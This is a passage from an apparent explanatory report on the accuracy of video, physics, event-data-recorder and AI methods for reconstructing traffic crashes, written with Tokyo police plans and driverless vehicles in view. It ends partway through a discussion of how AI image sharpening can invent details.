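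Police may not have the original file, because people sometimes film the playback screen with a phone and hand over that video instead. The clock shown in the picture is then the best remaining record of time. Molnar, Terpstra and Voitel (2025), in *Accuracy of Timestamps in Digital and Network Video Recorders*, compared such clocks with a timing light in 54 recordings from four recorders. On average, a displayed second differed from a true one by 3 milliseconds, and the largest difference was 22 milliseconds. An error of that size would change a speed calculated over one displayed second by 2.2 per cent, or about 2 km/h for a car at 85 km/h. This is fairly reassuring, but four recorders are a small sample of those in use in Tokyo.

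Parts of a single image are also recorded at different times, because most security cameras and dashcams use a rolling shutter, which scans the picture row by row. The bottom of a car and its roof are therefore captured at slightly different moments. At 36 rows per millisecond, a picture with 1,080 rows takes 30 milliseconds to scan, and a car at 100 km/h moves 83 cm in that time. In *ローリングシャッターカメラにおける高速移動体の3次元位置・速度の推定* (2023), 井元, 黒沢 and colleagues at Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science simulated a car approaching a camera at 100 km/h. Ignoring the rolling shutter made no difference while the car was far away, but within 2 metres it put the calculated position off by more than 30 cm. Correcting for the rolling shutter reduced that error to less than 1 cm.

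中島, 吉川 and colleagues (2026), in *走査時間を考慮した映像からの車両速度鑑定*, tested a similar correction in physical experiments. The conventional method gave speeds between 1.48 km/h too low and 1.46 km/h too high, while the corrected method was accurate to within 0.1 km/h. Both teams first had to measure how fast the camera scans, so the police would need the actual camera or at least an identical one.

### Matching the camera to the map

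The camera must be calibrated before software can convert a position in the image into a position on the road. To correct lens distortion, an analyst can mark lines that are straight in reality but curved in the image, such as a kerb or the edge of a building, and the software straightens them.

To find the camera's position and direction, the analyst clicks on something in the footage, such as the corner of a stop line, and then on the same corner in the point cloud. After several such pairs, the software searches for the camera position and direction that make the map points land on the matching image points:

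*place in the image = lens model applied to (camera's rotation × map point + camera's offset)*

If the road is flat, the analyst can use a shorter method called a homography, a grid of nine numbers that converts any image point on the road directly into road coordinates. Only the proportions between the numbers matter, which leaves eight unknowns. Each pair of points, one in the image and its match on the road, supplies two equations, so at least four pairs are needed. With exactly four, the fit is always perfect, even if the analyst has clicked on the wrong manhole cover, so detecting such a mistake requires additional pairs.

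Roads slope towards the gutter and rise over bridges. The Tokyo approach has an advantage over a flat plan because the software can use a point cloud to follow the camera's line of sight to the actual road surface.

For a fixed camera, much of the work has to be done only once. *Ground Plane Projection for Improved Traffic Analytics at Intersections* (2025) matched traffic cameras to an aerial photograph of each junction and calibrated once per site. Tokyo's police could calibrate cameras at busy junctions before any crash happens. After a crash, they would have to check the calibration against the footage, because a technician or a strong wind may have turned the camera since. A dashcam moves with its car, so the software has to work out the camera's position for every image.

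*Mobile Traffic Camera Calibration from Road Geometry for UAV-Based Traffic Surveillance* (2026) warns that a homography may be mathematically valid but geometrically poor if some of the chosen points are not on the road surface or have inconsistent coordinates. The paper checks its own calibration by drawing a grid with known spacing on the road plan and projecting it back onto the original image, where a layperson can see whether the lines follow the lanes.

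The usual measure of quality is the reprojection error, the average gap in the image between where the points should appear and where they do. *Beyond Reprojection Error* (2026) calls this only an indirect indicator of real-world accuracy. A more direct test for a crash scene would be to leave a few known distances out of the calibration, calculate them from the footage, and compare the results with the map.

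Position estimates become less accurate farther from the camera. On a flat road, the distance to a point is roughly the camera's height multiplied by its focal length in pixels, divided by how many rows the point lies below the horizon. For a camera 5 metres up with a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an error of one row moves a point by about 5 cm at 20 metres and about 85 cm at 80 metres. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) describes how a small mistake in where the software puts the horizon produces distance errors that grow with range. This mistake is the same in every image, so taking more images does not average it out.

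### What AI does in the calculation

渡邉 and 佐治 (2026) write in *ドライブレコーダー映像を用いた交通事故の状況解析* that police still analyze dashcam footage by eye, which is slow. They propose a method that tracks the movement of the road surface and the vehicle ahead to calculate speed and distance automatically. For security cameras, researchers usually automate the analysis in four steps.

The first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on many labelled pictures finds each vehicle or person in an image and draws a box around it. The second is tracking, which links the boxes from image to image so that each vehicle keeps one identity number. The simplest trackers link the boxes that overlap most. Others predict where a vehicle will be next, often with a Kalman filter, which mapping vehicles also use to combine sensor data. Some of these also compare the vehicles' appearance.

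The third step is to find where the vehicle touches the road. The centre of a simple box drawn around the vehicle is a poor estimate because it is at about the height of the car's doors, well above the ground. If a camera 5 metres up views a point 75 cm above the road at a distance of 60 metres, the line of sight meets the road about 10 metres behind the car. Gawroński and Czajewski (2026), in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane*, instead trained a second network to estimate the four corners of the vehicle's base, and averaged them to get its position.

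The last step uses the camera calibration to convert these image positions into road positions, then divides distance by time to get speed, as an officer would. It requires no AI. All the results are inferred content. An analyst can repeat the arithmetic by hand if the system saves the boxes, the contact points and the image times.

Many trackers also predict a car's position while it is hidden behind something, such as a van. A smooth line on a map would then include positions that no camera recorded, so the system should draw the predicted part differently.

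### How well the automated methods work

The best results are for ordinary traffic in full view. In *Efficient Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation*, Macko, Gajdošech and Kocur (2025) used BrnoCompSpeed, a set of 21 videos, each about an hour long, from seven places in the Czech city of Brno, with true speeds measured by a laser system. They tested their network on videos it had not been trained on. Their best version had a median error of 0.58 km/h and a mean of about 0.8 km/h, and 95 per cent of its errors were below about 2 km/h. These figures exclude the 8 or 9 per cent of vehicles it missed.

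Those figures are better than most manual ones, but the method suits steady traffic more than crashes. The software calculates each vehicle's speed from the median distance it moves between images, which discards the sudden changes an investigator is looking for. It also assumes that vehicles follow a straight road, which a spinning car doesn't do. According to Iuliani and colleagues, the cameras in Brno recorded 50 images per second and were very different from common security cameras.

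*Calibration-Free Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2026) describes calibration as a critical component of measuring speed from video. Most existing methods rely on fixed traffic cameras and standard road features, so speed is particularly hard to estimate where those features are unclear or missing. A back street without lane markings would be difficult, for example, though a 3D map could supply other landmarks.

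Position estimates are less accurate than speed estimates. Gawroński and Czajewski tested their method on 500 images from DAIR-V2X, a collection of roadside camera pictures in which the vehicles' positions are known.

| Group of vehicles | Number | Median position error |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 40 m from the camera | 1,139 | 0.91 m |
| 40 to 80 m | 2,877 | 0.90 m |
| More than 80 m | 3,092 | 1.84 m |
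| Cars | 6,209 | 1.05 m |
| Trucks and buses | 448 | 4.19 m |
| Fully visible | 2,797 | 1.17 m |
| Overlapping another vehicle in the image | 3,701 | 1.01 m |
| Cut off by the edge of the image | 610 | 1.88 m |

An error of 90 cm is half the width of a car, so the method could not show which side of the centre line a driver was on. Speed estimates would be less affected, because some of the error probably repeats from one image to the next and cancels out. The results for trucks and buses are poor enough that a person should mark their wheels by hand.

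The way the researchers counted probably explains why obstructions seem to do no harm in the table. They classed vehicles as obstructed when their boxes overlapped, which would include the vehicle in front, even if nothing hid it. They also left out 467 of the 7,579 vehicles because the detector missed them or drew their boxes too inaccurately, and these may well include some of the most thoroughly hidden ones.

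Gawroński and Czajewski also warn that the method may do worse with camera angles unlike those in its training pictures. A network they trained only on simulated streets drew much less accurate boxes on real ones. Tokyo's police would therefore have to test any such system on the cameras it would use.

The test closest to police work is *ForeSpeed*, in which analysts marked the wheels by hand. Iuliani and colleagues drove a pickup truck past six security cameras at about 30 mph (48 km/h) and saved the videos at between 5 and 30 images per second, with different levels of compression. About 85 per cent of the calculated speeds were within 2 mph of the truth. When the road ran steeply away from the camera, the speeds were about as accurate, but the calculated margin of error sometimes exceeded 12 mph. A result of 30 mph give or take 12 covers everything from 29 to 68 km/h, so police could not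 use it to tell whether a driver had broken a 50 km/h limit.

Most of the team work for Amped Software, which sells the tested program. They used only one vehicle at one speed and left out videos in which they could not see the wheels clearly for the whole path. Even so, the results from ordinary cameras are encouraging.

Some crashes will happen too quickly for automated methods to measure speed. A traffic camera system in *Intelligent CCTV for Urban Design* (2026) reports a speed only after following a vehicle for about half a second. A car at 100 km/h covers 14 metres in that time and may have left the frame.

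Night footage is the largest gap in the evidence. Neither Macko and colleagues nor Gawroński and Czajewski report separate results for darkness, although many of Tokyo's fatal crashes happen at night. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) uses a separate network for night images because of their glare, noise and low brightness, but it tests vehicle detection, not speed measurement. Cameras also tend to use longer exposures in the dark, which blurs moving vehicles. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. AI could sharpen the picture but might add detail that the camera did not record.

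A human analyst can sometimes find other clues at night. In the British example, the car's headlights lit the lane markings ahead of it, which helped the examiner judge its position across the road. A network trained to find the corners of a car in daylight might not use such a clue.

There is also little evidence about people on foot or on two wheels, whom these crashes most often kill. The vehicles in Gawroński and Czajewski's test were all cars, vans, trucks and buses. For people on foot, *GateTrace* (2026) describes a video study of crowds at the tunnel entrances of a football stadium. One automated method matched 103 of 129 crossings in which the person was clearly visible, but only 40 of 138 in which the person was mostly hidden. The method would probably do better at a pedestrian crossing, which is much less crowded than a stadium tunnel, but a pedestrian stepping out from behind a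 parked van is also mostly hidden at the critical moment.

### Two failures the police have already had

The National Police Agency describes two mistakes that officers made with dashcam footage, and an automated system could repeat both. In the first, officers were trying to calculate the speed of a suspect's car as it passed a car with a dashcam. They did not identify the suspect's car carefully enough, calculated the speed of a different vehicle, and had to redo the work after the mistake was discovered.

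A tracker makes the same mistake when two vehicles swap identity numbers, or when one vehicle disappears and comes back with a new number. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) reports tests of a new tracker on existing drone footage of traffic. The tracker gave a new number to a vehicle that had been out of sight for 50 images, which is less than two seconds at 30 images per second. In one video of three vehicles passing under a bridge, three well-known trackers changed all the vehicles' numbers, while the new tracker and an older one kept them.

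If the tracker gives a car a new number, the error is fairly harmless because the track breaks and someone has to look into it. A swap is worse because the track looks complete while its second half belongs to another car. Tracking research often counts swaps, but for a crash their duration matters more. *FC-Track* (2026) measures both. A swap that lasts two images adds a little noise, but one that lasts until the collision assigns the speed to the wrong driver. Better trackers reduce the problem, but following an object that is fully hidden for a long time is still an open problem, according to *SAMOFT* (2026).

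To catch this, an officer should watch the original footage with the boxes drawn on it and confirm that each box is on the same vehicle before and after every gap or overlap. The number plate is the best evidence, but a dent, a roof rack or a broken light may also do. The system could help by listing every point at which the tracked vehicle was hidden or close to a similar one. The officer couldn't make this check if the software showed only the finished track on a map.

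In the second failure, officers calculated a vehicle's speed from several dashcams but never compared all the footage to check where the vehicle was. Its position differed from one recorder to the next, and the calculated speed had a large error.

An automated system could produce conflicting results on a larger scale, because every camera has its own calibration and clock. If the software averages the results, it hides the disagreement. Clock differences are a particular danger, because a tenth of a second between two cameras puts a car travelling at 50 km/h 1.4 metres out of place. If the car left one camera's view before entering the other's, that error would directly affect the calculated distance or time between the two sightings.

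Investigators can check for errors by calculating the vehicle's position and speed from each camera separately before combining the results. They can synchronise the cameras using an event that both recorded, such as a traffic light changing or a brake light coming on, and then plot the vehicle's position from each camera at the same instant on the map. If the positions differ by more than their error ranges allow, at least one calibration, clock or identification is wrong, and investigators should find out which before they report a speed. The cameras' results can agree and still be wrong if officers calibrated all the cameras to the same faulty map, so an independent source, such as the car's event data recorder, is also worth checking.

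## Calculating the collision from physical traces and vehicle data

When no camera recorded the impact, investigators reconstruct it from where the vehicles stopped, the marks they made on the way and the depth of the damage. Sometimes a recorder in one of the vehicles also stored its speed. Jiji mentions only 3D data and camera footage as inputs to the Tokyo system, so it is unclear whether the system would use any of this evidence or investigators would analyse it separately.

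### From a slide to a speed

A sliding car loses its energy to friction between the tyres and the road. Setting the energy it had at the start equal to the energy friction removed along the way gives its speed when the slide began:

*speed = √(2 × friction × gravity × distance)*

The speed is in metres per second, the distance is in metres, and gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared. The friction coefficient has no unit and is often around 0.7 for tyres on dry asphalt and lower in the wet. The car's mass cancels out because a heavier car has more energy to lose but also presses harder on the road.

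To get from the slide back to the moment before the impact, investigators use conservation of momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, and the total for both cars is practically the same just before and just after a collision, because the impact is too short for friction to change it much. If the cars stay together afterwards:

*mass 1 × speed 1 + mass 2 × speed 2 = (mass 1 + mass 2) × shared speed*

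Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 1,000 kg car and the two slide together for 12 metres. If the coefficient of friction is 0.7, they began the slide at 12.8 metres per second, or 46 km/h. The moving car's momentum before impact equalled the combined momentum of both cars just after it, so it was travelling at about 77 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.6, its speed comes to about 71 km/h, and with 0.8, about 82 km/h.

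An investigator who knows only that the road was dry can therefore narrow the speed only to a range of 11 km/h, before counting any other error. A 10 cm error in the length of the slide changes the calculated speed by only 0.3 km/h, so a more precise road map would hardly help. Measuring the friction, for instance by braking a test car hard on the same surface in similar weather, would help much more.

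The direction in which the cars move after impact also matters. When two cars collide at right angles, investigators can apply the momentum rule separately along each street, which gives two equations for the two unknown speeds. Suppose the heavier car was heading east and the lighter one north, and they slid off together at 46 km/h, 30 degrees north of east. The eastbound car was then travelling at 67 km/h and the northbound one at 58 km/h. If the true angle was 35 degrees, the speeds become 63 and 66 km/h, making the northbound car the faster one. An error of five degrees is easy to make because a car that rotates after impact rarely leaves a straight path.

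Momentum calculations are of little use when a car hits a pedestrian, which is how many of Tokyo's victims die. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 60 kg person at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h. Investigators can instead use the distance from the point of impact to where the person came to rest. The sliding formula gives the speed of someone thrown horizontally, while someone thrown upwards at the most effective angle would have needed less speed to travel as far. For a distance of 15 metres and a friction coefficient of 0.7, this gives a range of 42 to 52 km/h. The car was probably going somewhat faster than the person it threw, but on a street with a 50 km/h limit, this estimate alone would not settle whether the driver was speeding. Investigators also need to know where the impact happened, and if no camera recorded it, they may have to rely on the driver's account.

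### Different histories that fit the same traces

The worked example assumes that the struck car was stationary, that both cars' tyres were sliding, and that the road was level. The 12 metre slide does not prove any of these assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time. Its last column gives the speed the struck car gained in the impact, a figure some vehicles record.

| What really happened | First car's speed at impact (km/h) | Speed gained by the struck car (km/h) |
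|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 77 | 46 |
| Friction was 0.6 | 71 | 43 |
| Friction was 0.8 | 82 | 49 |
| The slide was 11 m long | 74 | 44 |
| The slide was 13 m long | 80 | 48 |
| The struck car held 150 kg of people and luggage | 82 | 46 |
| The road sloped down by 5 per cent | 74 | 45 |
| The struck car's wheels turned freely | 60 | 36 |
| The struck car was already moving forward at 20 km/h | 64 | 26 |

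The last two rows matter most because a driver who hit an unbraked car at 60 km/h could leave both vehicles in exactly the same places as one who hit a braked car at 77 km/h. Investigators might be able to tell the two cases apart from tyre marks, but modern anti-lock brakes often leave faint marks or none.

Damage can rule out some of these histories, because bending metal takes energy. The collision in the original example absorbed about 137 kilojoules. It would have absorbed 82 kilojoules if the struck car's wheels were turning freely, and 44 if that car was already moving at 20 km/h, which would have left much shallower dents. Investigators can estimate the absorbed energy by comparing the depth of the dents with crash tests of the same model, though rust, earlier repairs and an off-centre impact make the estimate less exact.

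All these figures are speeds at impact. If the first driver had braked just as hard for 15 metres before hitting the other car, the driver would have been travelling at about 93 km/h when the braking began. An officer who found no mark from that braking, perhaps because traffic had worn it away, would still calculate 77 km/h and might underestimate the approach speed by 16 km/h.

A 3D map can supply the slope and the distances, but not the friction that night, the weight of the passengers or whether anyone was braking.

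### How simulation software searches for an answer

Real collisions involve rotation, glancing blows and second impacts, which soon make the arithmetic too long to do by hand. Simulation software takes it over. The investigator enters the vehicles' masses and dimensions, the road surface and a first guess at each car's speed, direction and position. The program calculates the impact, moves both cars forward in small time steps until they stop, and compares the result with the evidence. Then it changes the guesses and runs again, keeping the changes that reduce the mismatch:

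*mismatch = sum of ((simulated value − measured value) ÷ measurement error)²*

Dividing by the measurement error gives more weight to a resting position measured to 5 cm than to a crush depth known to the nearest 10 cm. Someone has to choose these error values, and the choice can change the result.

Reconstructions often use a rigid-body model of the collision, which treats each car as a solid object that receives one sharp push at one point. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* describes a search of this kind that was tried on actual collisions, and recommends combining it with recorder data when there is no video. Rigid-body models run fast enough to repeat thousands of times, but they leave out how the metal folds.

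A simulation can match the resting places of two cars perfectly and still have the wrong speeds, because many combinations of conditions lead to the same result. The resting places supply six numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each car. There are at least eleven unknowns: two speeds, two directions of travel, two headings at impact, the two coordinates of the point of impact, the friction, and how hard each car braked afterwards. Tyre marks and damage narrow the possibilities, as does the fact that cars usually travel in the direction they are facing. But a program that returns only the best fit leaves out others that fit almost as well. It would be safer to run the simulation many times with different plausible values for friction, mass and braking, keep every run that matches the evidence within its measurement errors, and report the full range of speeds.

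Newer software can place a crash in a realistic copy of a street. *Real2Sim* (2026) builds its scenes from millions of small coloured blobs, gives them material properties and calculates how they move when vehicles collide at different starting speeds. It simulates invented crashes to provide rare situations for developing self-driving cars. The same technique could show a real crash, but investigators would still have to work out the starting speeds from the evidence, because a lifelike picture adds no information about them.

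### What event data recorders add and omit

An event data recorder can replace several of those assumptions with measurements. *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that these recorders typically cover the last five to ten seconds before a crash, with values such as the car's speed, the positions of the brake and accelerator pedals, and sideways acceleration. Many also store how much the speed changed during the impact.

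This last value is a strong check because it can distinguish between collisions that leave the cars in the same resting places, even if only the struck car has a recorder. In the worked example, the struck car gained 46 km/h. Because momentum is conserved, the heavier car must have lost two thirds of that, or 31 km/h, so their speeds differed by 77 km/h before impact. This calculation requires no assumption about friction. If the recorder showed a gain of 36 km/h instead, the struck car's wheels were probably turning freely.

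Event data recorders save data permanently only when something triggers them. American rules define the trigger as a speed change of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, about four times the speed a car loses when it hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h. A recorder with only that trigger would store nothing from such a collision, so there may be no record of the most common kind of fatal accident in Tokyo.

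Xu and colleagues point out that time zero in a vehicle's crash record is the moment the recorder was triggered, which may not be the moment of contact. Many recorders also save the speed only twice a second. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared loses almost 13 km/h in half a second, so the last stored speed could be well above the speed at impact. Recorders usually calculate speed from wheel rotation, so the stored speed is too low when the wheels lock and too high when they lose grip and spin.

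One crash can also leave several overlapping records, and investigators have to match each one to the right impact. *Traffic accident analysis using EDR data* (2025) argues for using recorder data with the example of a driver whose reckless overtaking on a highway led to several collisions among three vehicles. In such a case, matching a record to the wrong impact could lead investigators to blame the wrong driver.

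Because a recorder doesn't store a car's position, investigators can calculate its path by adding up short steps, using the speed for the length of each step and the yaw rate, the rate at which the car turns, for its direction. *Study on a Method for Reconstructing Pre-Crash Situations* (2024) does this and then combines the path with dashcam video. Errors also add up with each step. If a yaw sensor is wrong by half a degree per second, the calculated position of a car travelling at 50 km/h is 1.5 metres too far to one side after five seconds, enough to put the car in the wrong part of the lane. *Accident Reconstruction Based on EDR Records* (2007) compared a car's true speed and path with those obtained from recorder output in straight braking, a double lane change and a sudden turn of the steering wheel. A video frame or tyre mark that fixes the car's position at one instant keeps such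 errors from growing.

Commercial vehicles may hold further data. Standard fleet trackers log a vehicle's activity every second, and some advanced ones take accelerometer readings milliseconds apart, according to the encyclopedia article *Traffic collision reconstruction*. Some trackers also calculate speed from satellite positions. Envista Forensics warns in *How Emerging Technologies Impact Vehicle Accident Reconstruction* that these speeds tend to be significantly wrong when the positions are far apart in time, because they ignore any braking or acceleration in between. Video event recorders save video and acceleration data when they detect a jolt. Speeds calculated from these data may differ from those in the engine's computer or from a classic reconstruction, according to *Analysis of Video Event Recorder Data Used for Accident Reconstruction* (2014).

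Such disagreements are useful if investigators see them. *Verification and Complement of EDR Speed Data* found that speeds from dashcam footage of real collisions closely matched those in the recorders. Two sources with different weaknesses are rarely wrong in the same way, so a match is better evidence than either source alone.

### Putting recorder, satellite and video data together

*Multisource data alignment and fusion for traffic accident reconstruction* (Cui, 2026), a July paper by Tao Cui of Mercedes-Benz Group China, combines recorder data, satellite positions and video in a single computer simulation. The first step is to put them on one timeline, since each device has its own clock. The recorder can then supply the speed and braking, the satellite data the rough location, and the video the positions at particular moments.

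Cui reports a speed error of less than 1.0 km/h, an error of 0.3 metres in the final parking position, and more than 95 per cent "accuracy" in reproducing the accident. If these figures held for ordinary cases, the method would be more precise than almost any calculation from traces.

But it is hard to know what these figures measure. Cui describes the test as a verification on real accident cases, but the abstract does not give the number of cases, the source of the true speeds or a definition of accuracy. It also leaves open whether the data used to check the result were separate from the data used to produce it. If the simulation takes its speed from the recorder and the test then compares it with the recorder, a difference of under 1 km/h shows only that the software reproduced its input. The small error would be much stronger evidence of accuracy if Cui had reconstructed the speed from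 the video and the traces alone, then compared it with the recorder's data.

The parking position is even weaker evidence. In the worked example, the cars stop after exactly 12 metres both at 77 km/h with friction of 0.7 and at 71 km/h with friction of 0.6. A simulation could therefore match the parking position to the centimetre and still get the speed wrong by 6 km/h. For now, Cui's paper supports collecting all three kinds of data, but it doesn't justify giving a Tokyo reconstruction an error range of 1 km/h.

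### AI that works from reports and crash videos

Cui's method is mostly conventional simulation. Other researchers have used language models for parts of the work. Xu and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on 277 American rear-end collisions from 2017 to 2022 in which the car in front had been slowing down. Each case included a written description, coded data, a scene diagram that investigators had drawn from field measurements and interviews, and at least one recorder file.

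First, Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, read the description and the diagram and wrote an account of the crash. A second model, either DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared this account with the recorder data. It had to identify the striking vehicle, the struck vehicle and, for each vehicle, the recorder file from the first collision. If any of the four answers was wrong, the trial counted as a failure. The researchers ran every case five times with each of the three models, 4,155 trials in all, and report no failures.

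In 238 of the cases, each impact had one recorder file, and two human analysts also got all of these right. The other 39 had several files for the same impact, sometimes overlapping or inconsistent. On these, the analysts were right in 72 of 78 judgments (92.3 per cent). They took about six and a half minutes per case, while the AI took between 23 and 44 seconds. Neither analyst had formal training in accident reconstruction. The same two analysts also set the reference answers by agreement, after another language model had flagged possible conflicts, so the hard cases have no answer key from outside the study.

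Much of the credit goes to the instructions. The researchers wrote five rules into them, for example that a missing file must be reported as missing and that time zero may not be the moment of contact. Without these rules, accuracy fell from 99.7 to 96.5 per cent. (The first of these figures does not quite fit the perfect score in the main test.)

The result is impressive for sorting files, a tedious task that people get wrong, but it is much less than a reconstruction. The models calculated no speeds or positions, and they started from a diagram and a description that trained investigators had already made. They were instructed to trust the text over the diagram when the two conflicted, so an officer's mistake in the text would probably have been repeated in the answer. Rear-end collisions are also among the simplest, since there is seldom much doubt about who hit whom.

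Reading the diagrams was harder than the reasoning. Most of the models the team tried in mid-2025 copied labels and logos from the page instead of working out where the cars were, so the team chose Claude 3.7 for this stage. Current models are much better with images, but an investigator should still check an AI's reading against the scene diagram.

Most other work with language models is about the reports themselves. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a model searched 500 crash narratives for factors that the official data had missed, such as alcohol. It was 96 per cent accurate and took 7 minutes, while human experts took an average of 25 hours. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) similarly tests newer models on police narratives. A review, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*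 (2025), also covers models that infer the severity of a crash from its description and a proposal to write whole crash reports from the pictures, sound and location data on smartphones. These tools could save police a good deal of desk work, but they only classify or summarise what somebody has already written down.

Reconstruction from video is closer to the Tokyo plan, but the collision itself is hard to reconstruct this way. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) recovers the 3D motion of colliding vehicles from ordinary videos without calibrating the camera. It mainly tests whether crashes in AI-generated videos obey physics, but it needs real crashes for comparison. The usual detection and tracking software often failed on the real crashes because of motion blur, large changes of viewpoint and vehicles hiding one another, so the researchers marked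 the colliding vehicles in those videos by hand.

A 3D tracker then produced pieces of each vehicle's path, which often broke off under strong acceleration or a sudden change of direction. A second program, which outlines each object in the picture, joined the pieces, and depth estimates restored the real-world scale. The finished paths are relative to the camera, so police would still need to match the camera to a map to find out which lane a car was in. Any automatic system in Tokyo would probably also track vehicles well on the approach but need a person to check every image from just before the impact until the vehicles stop.

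### The digital recreation planned in Pune

In 2024, police in Pune reportedly considered digitally recreating a single crash, in which the drunk driver of a Porsche killed two people. The victims were riding a motorcycle, though DeGeurin describes them as pedestrians. The motorcycle changes the physics because it leaves scrapes on the road and takes up more of the car's momentum than a person on foot.

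It is unclear whether a court ever saw such a recreation, and no speeds, error ranges or descriptions of the method have been published. The Pune case shows that police are interested in the idea, but Tokyo cannot learn anything from it about accuracy. A recreation could at best have shown the car's speed and how it hit the motorcycle, so other evidence had to show that the driver was drunk.

### Driverless vehicles and the new Tokyo unit

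Tokyo's police will soon have to investigate vehicles that record far more than an ordinary car does. *警視庁に自動運転事故の専門部署* (*Saitama Shimbun*, 9 October 2026) reported that the force had decided to set up an "automated driving planning office" (a provisional name) as early as next spring. The office would work on preventing and investigating accidents involving automated driving, and would be the first specialised unit of its kind in a Japanese police force. The National Police Agency, which oversees the forces, already has an office with the same name, whose head presented *自動運転の実現に向けた警察の取組について* (National Police Agency, 2025) last December. *Japans Hauptstadtpolizei richtet eigene Einheit für autonome Fahrzeuge ein* (Ziegler, 2026) also gives spring as the date for the Tokyo unit. None of these reports connects the unit with the reconstruction system.

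The police plan coincides with preparations for driverless taxis in Tokyo. The taxi app company GO, the American developer Waymo and the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu want to start Japan's first commercial driverless service there in 2027, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*. They have been testing in seven wards since April 2025 with drivers on board. They plan to begin with a small number of cars and expand to about 100 in key areas of the city, according to Teraz.sk's *Tokijská polícia vytvorí oddelenie na nehody vozidiel bez vodiča* (2026).

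A driverless car typically carries several cameras, radar and often laser scanners, and its computer can log its position, the objects it detected and the commands it sent to the steering and brakes. These records could supply nearly everything that the worked example had to assume. However, they mix measurements, such as a laser scan of a pedestrian, with the software's inferences, such as the entry "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". If a person appears in the scan but not in the list of detected objects, the software's failure to detect them may explain the crash.

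On 29 August 2025, an automated minibus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, suddenly turned left on a main road and hit a roadside tree. Three of the 15 people on board had minor injuries. In *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), Tokyo's Bureau of Urban Development found three technical causes: the system used out-of-date position data, it turned the steering wheel abruptly, and its collision avoidance did not activate. A perfect 3D reconstruction from street cameras would have shown the turn and the tree but not these causes, and a viewer could easily have blamed the driver.

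In February 2026, another of the city's buses with automated functions hit a kerb near Shin-Kiba Station, injuring no one. At first the city could not say whether the bus had been driving itself, according to *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*, an entry in The Machine Record's register of incidents. Skid marks and footage would not have shown whether the automated system was in control.

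Getting the data may be harder than analysing them. The National Police Agency and the transport ministry commissioned an expert committee on accidents with automated vehicles, which has operated since fiscal 2020. The ministry's *自動運転車事故の原因究明・調査分析* lists the state of the automated system, the driving environment and the driver's response as factors the committee's investigations have to consider. The committee has seven experts and meets about four times a year. Its chair, the engineer Yoshihiro Suda, explains in *原因究明と再発防止のための事故調査及び情報共有について* (2024) that it deals in principle with Level 3 and above, where the system does the driving at least some of the time. Both buses were running at Level 2, which requires a driver to supervise.

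The Digital Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* (2024) reported that, as of August 2024, the committee also had no legal powers and depended on voluntary cooperation. It called for an independent body with such powers. The police can get a warrant for the data, but reading the files may take software and knowledge that only the manufacturer has, even when its own system is under suspicion. The new unit would need people who can check the raw sensor data themselves.

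## How AI can add details that nothing recorded

DeGeurin's warning about fabricated data applies much more to some steps of a reconstruction than to others. Redrawing a blurred face with AI leaves far more room for invented details than measuring the distance between two points.

### One hidden second

Suppose a street camera that records 15 images per second films a cyclist riding at 18 km/h. The cyclist passes behind a parked van and reappears one second later, 5 metres further on. Moments later, a car hits the cyclist. The driver says the cyclist swerved behind the van and came out without looking.

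The camera recorded the cyclist on either side of the van, but the 14 images it recorded in between show only the van.

Investigators can still infer a good deal about the gap. The cyclist's average speed behind the van was 5 metres in one second, or 18 km/h. If the cyclist was also riding at 18 km/h in the same direction just before and just after the gap, there is a limit to how far they can have strayed from a steady, straight ride:

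*largest deviation = fastest possible change in speed or direction × hidden time² ÷ 16*

The divisor is 16 because the cyclist needs time to return to the straight path. The cyclist spends a quarter of the second moving away from it, half turning back and a quarter straightening up. If sideways acceleration is limited to 3 metres per second squared, which is a fairly sharp swerve, the largest deviation is 19 cm. It grows to 75 cm if the van hides the cyclist for two seconds and to 1.7 metres for three. These figures leave out errors in the measured positions and speeds, but they make a wide swerve behind the van unlikely. If the car had hit the cyclist behind the van, there would be no second sighting, and investigators would divide by 2 instead of 16. The cyclist could then have been 1.5 metres from the expected place after one second.

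The camera did not record whether the cyclist looked round, and no formula can recover that information. An animation of the hidden second still has to show the cyclist's head facing some direction, and the AI generates that direction.

If a tracker fills the gap by extending the last known speed according to a stated rule and gives an error range, the path it draws is inferred. A neural network trained on thousands of journeys may instead fill the gap with what cyclists usually do, and that path is generated even if it happens to be right. The two paths can look identical on a map. A filled-in stretch is often smoother than the rest, because positions taken from real images jitter a little, but many programs remove this clue by smoothing the whole path.

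### Sharpening a blurred image

An investigator might enlarge the image to see the cyclist's face or the car's number plate better. Making it four times as wide and four times as tall produces 16 pixels for every one the camera recorded. Older methods calculate the values of these pixels with a fixed formula. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel, while bilinear and bicubic interpolation blend several of the surrounding ones. The enlarged image has no more detail than the original, and anyone who applies the same formula gets the same picture.

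AI sharpening is meant to add the detail missing from a blurred image, but many different sharp images would shrink to the same blurred one. According to *Hallucination Score* (2025), networks trained only to minimise the error in each pixel average over these possibilities, so their output looks blurred where the detail is uncertain. Generative networks pick one possibility, so their output is sharp everywhere, even where it is completely wrong.

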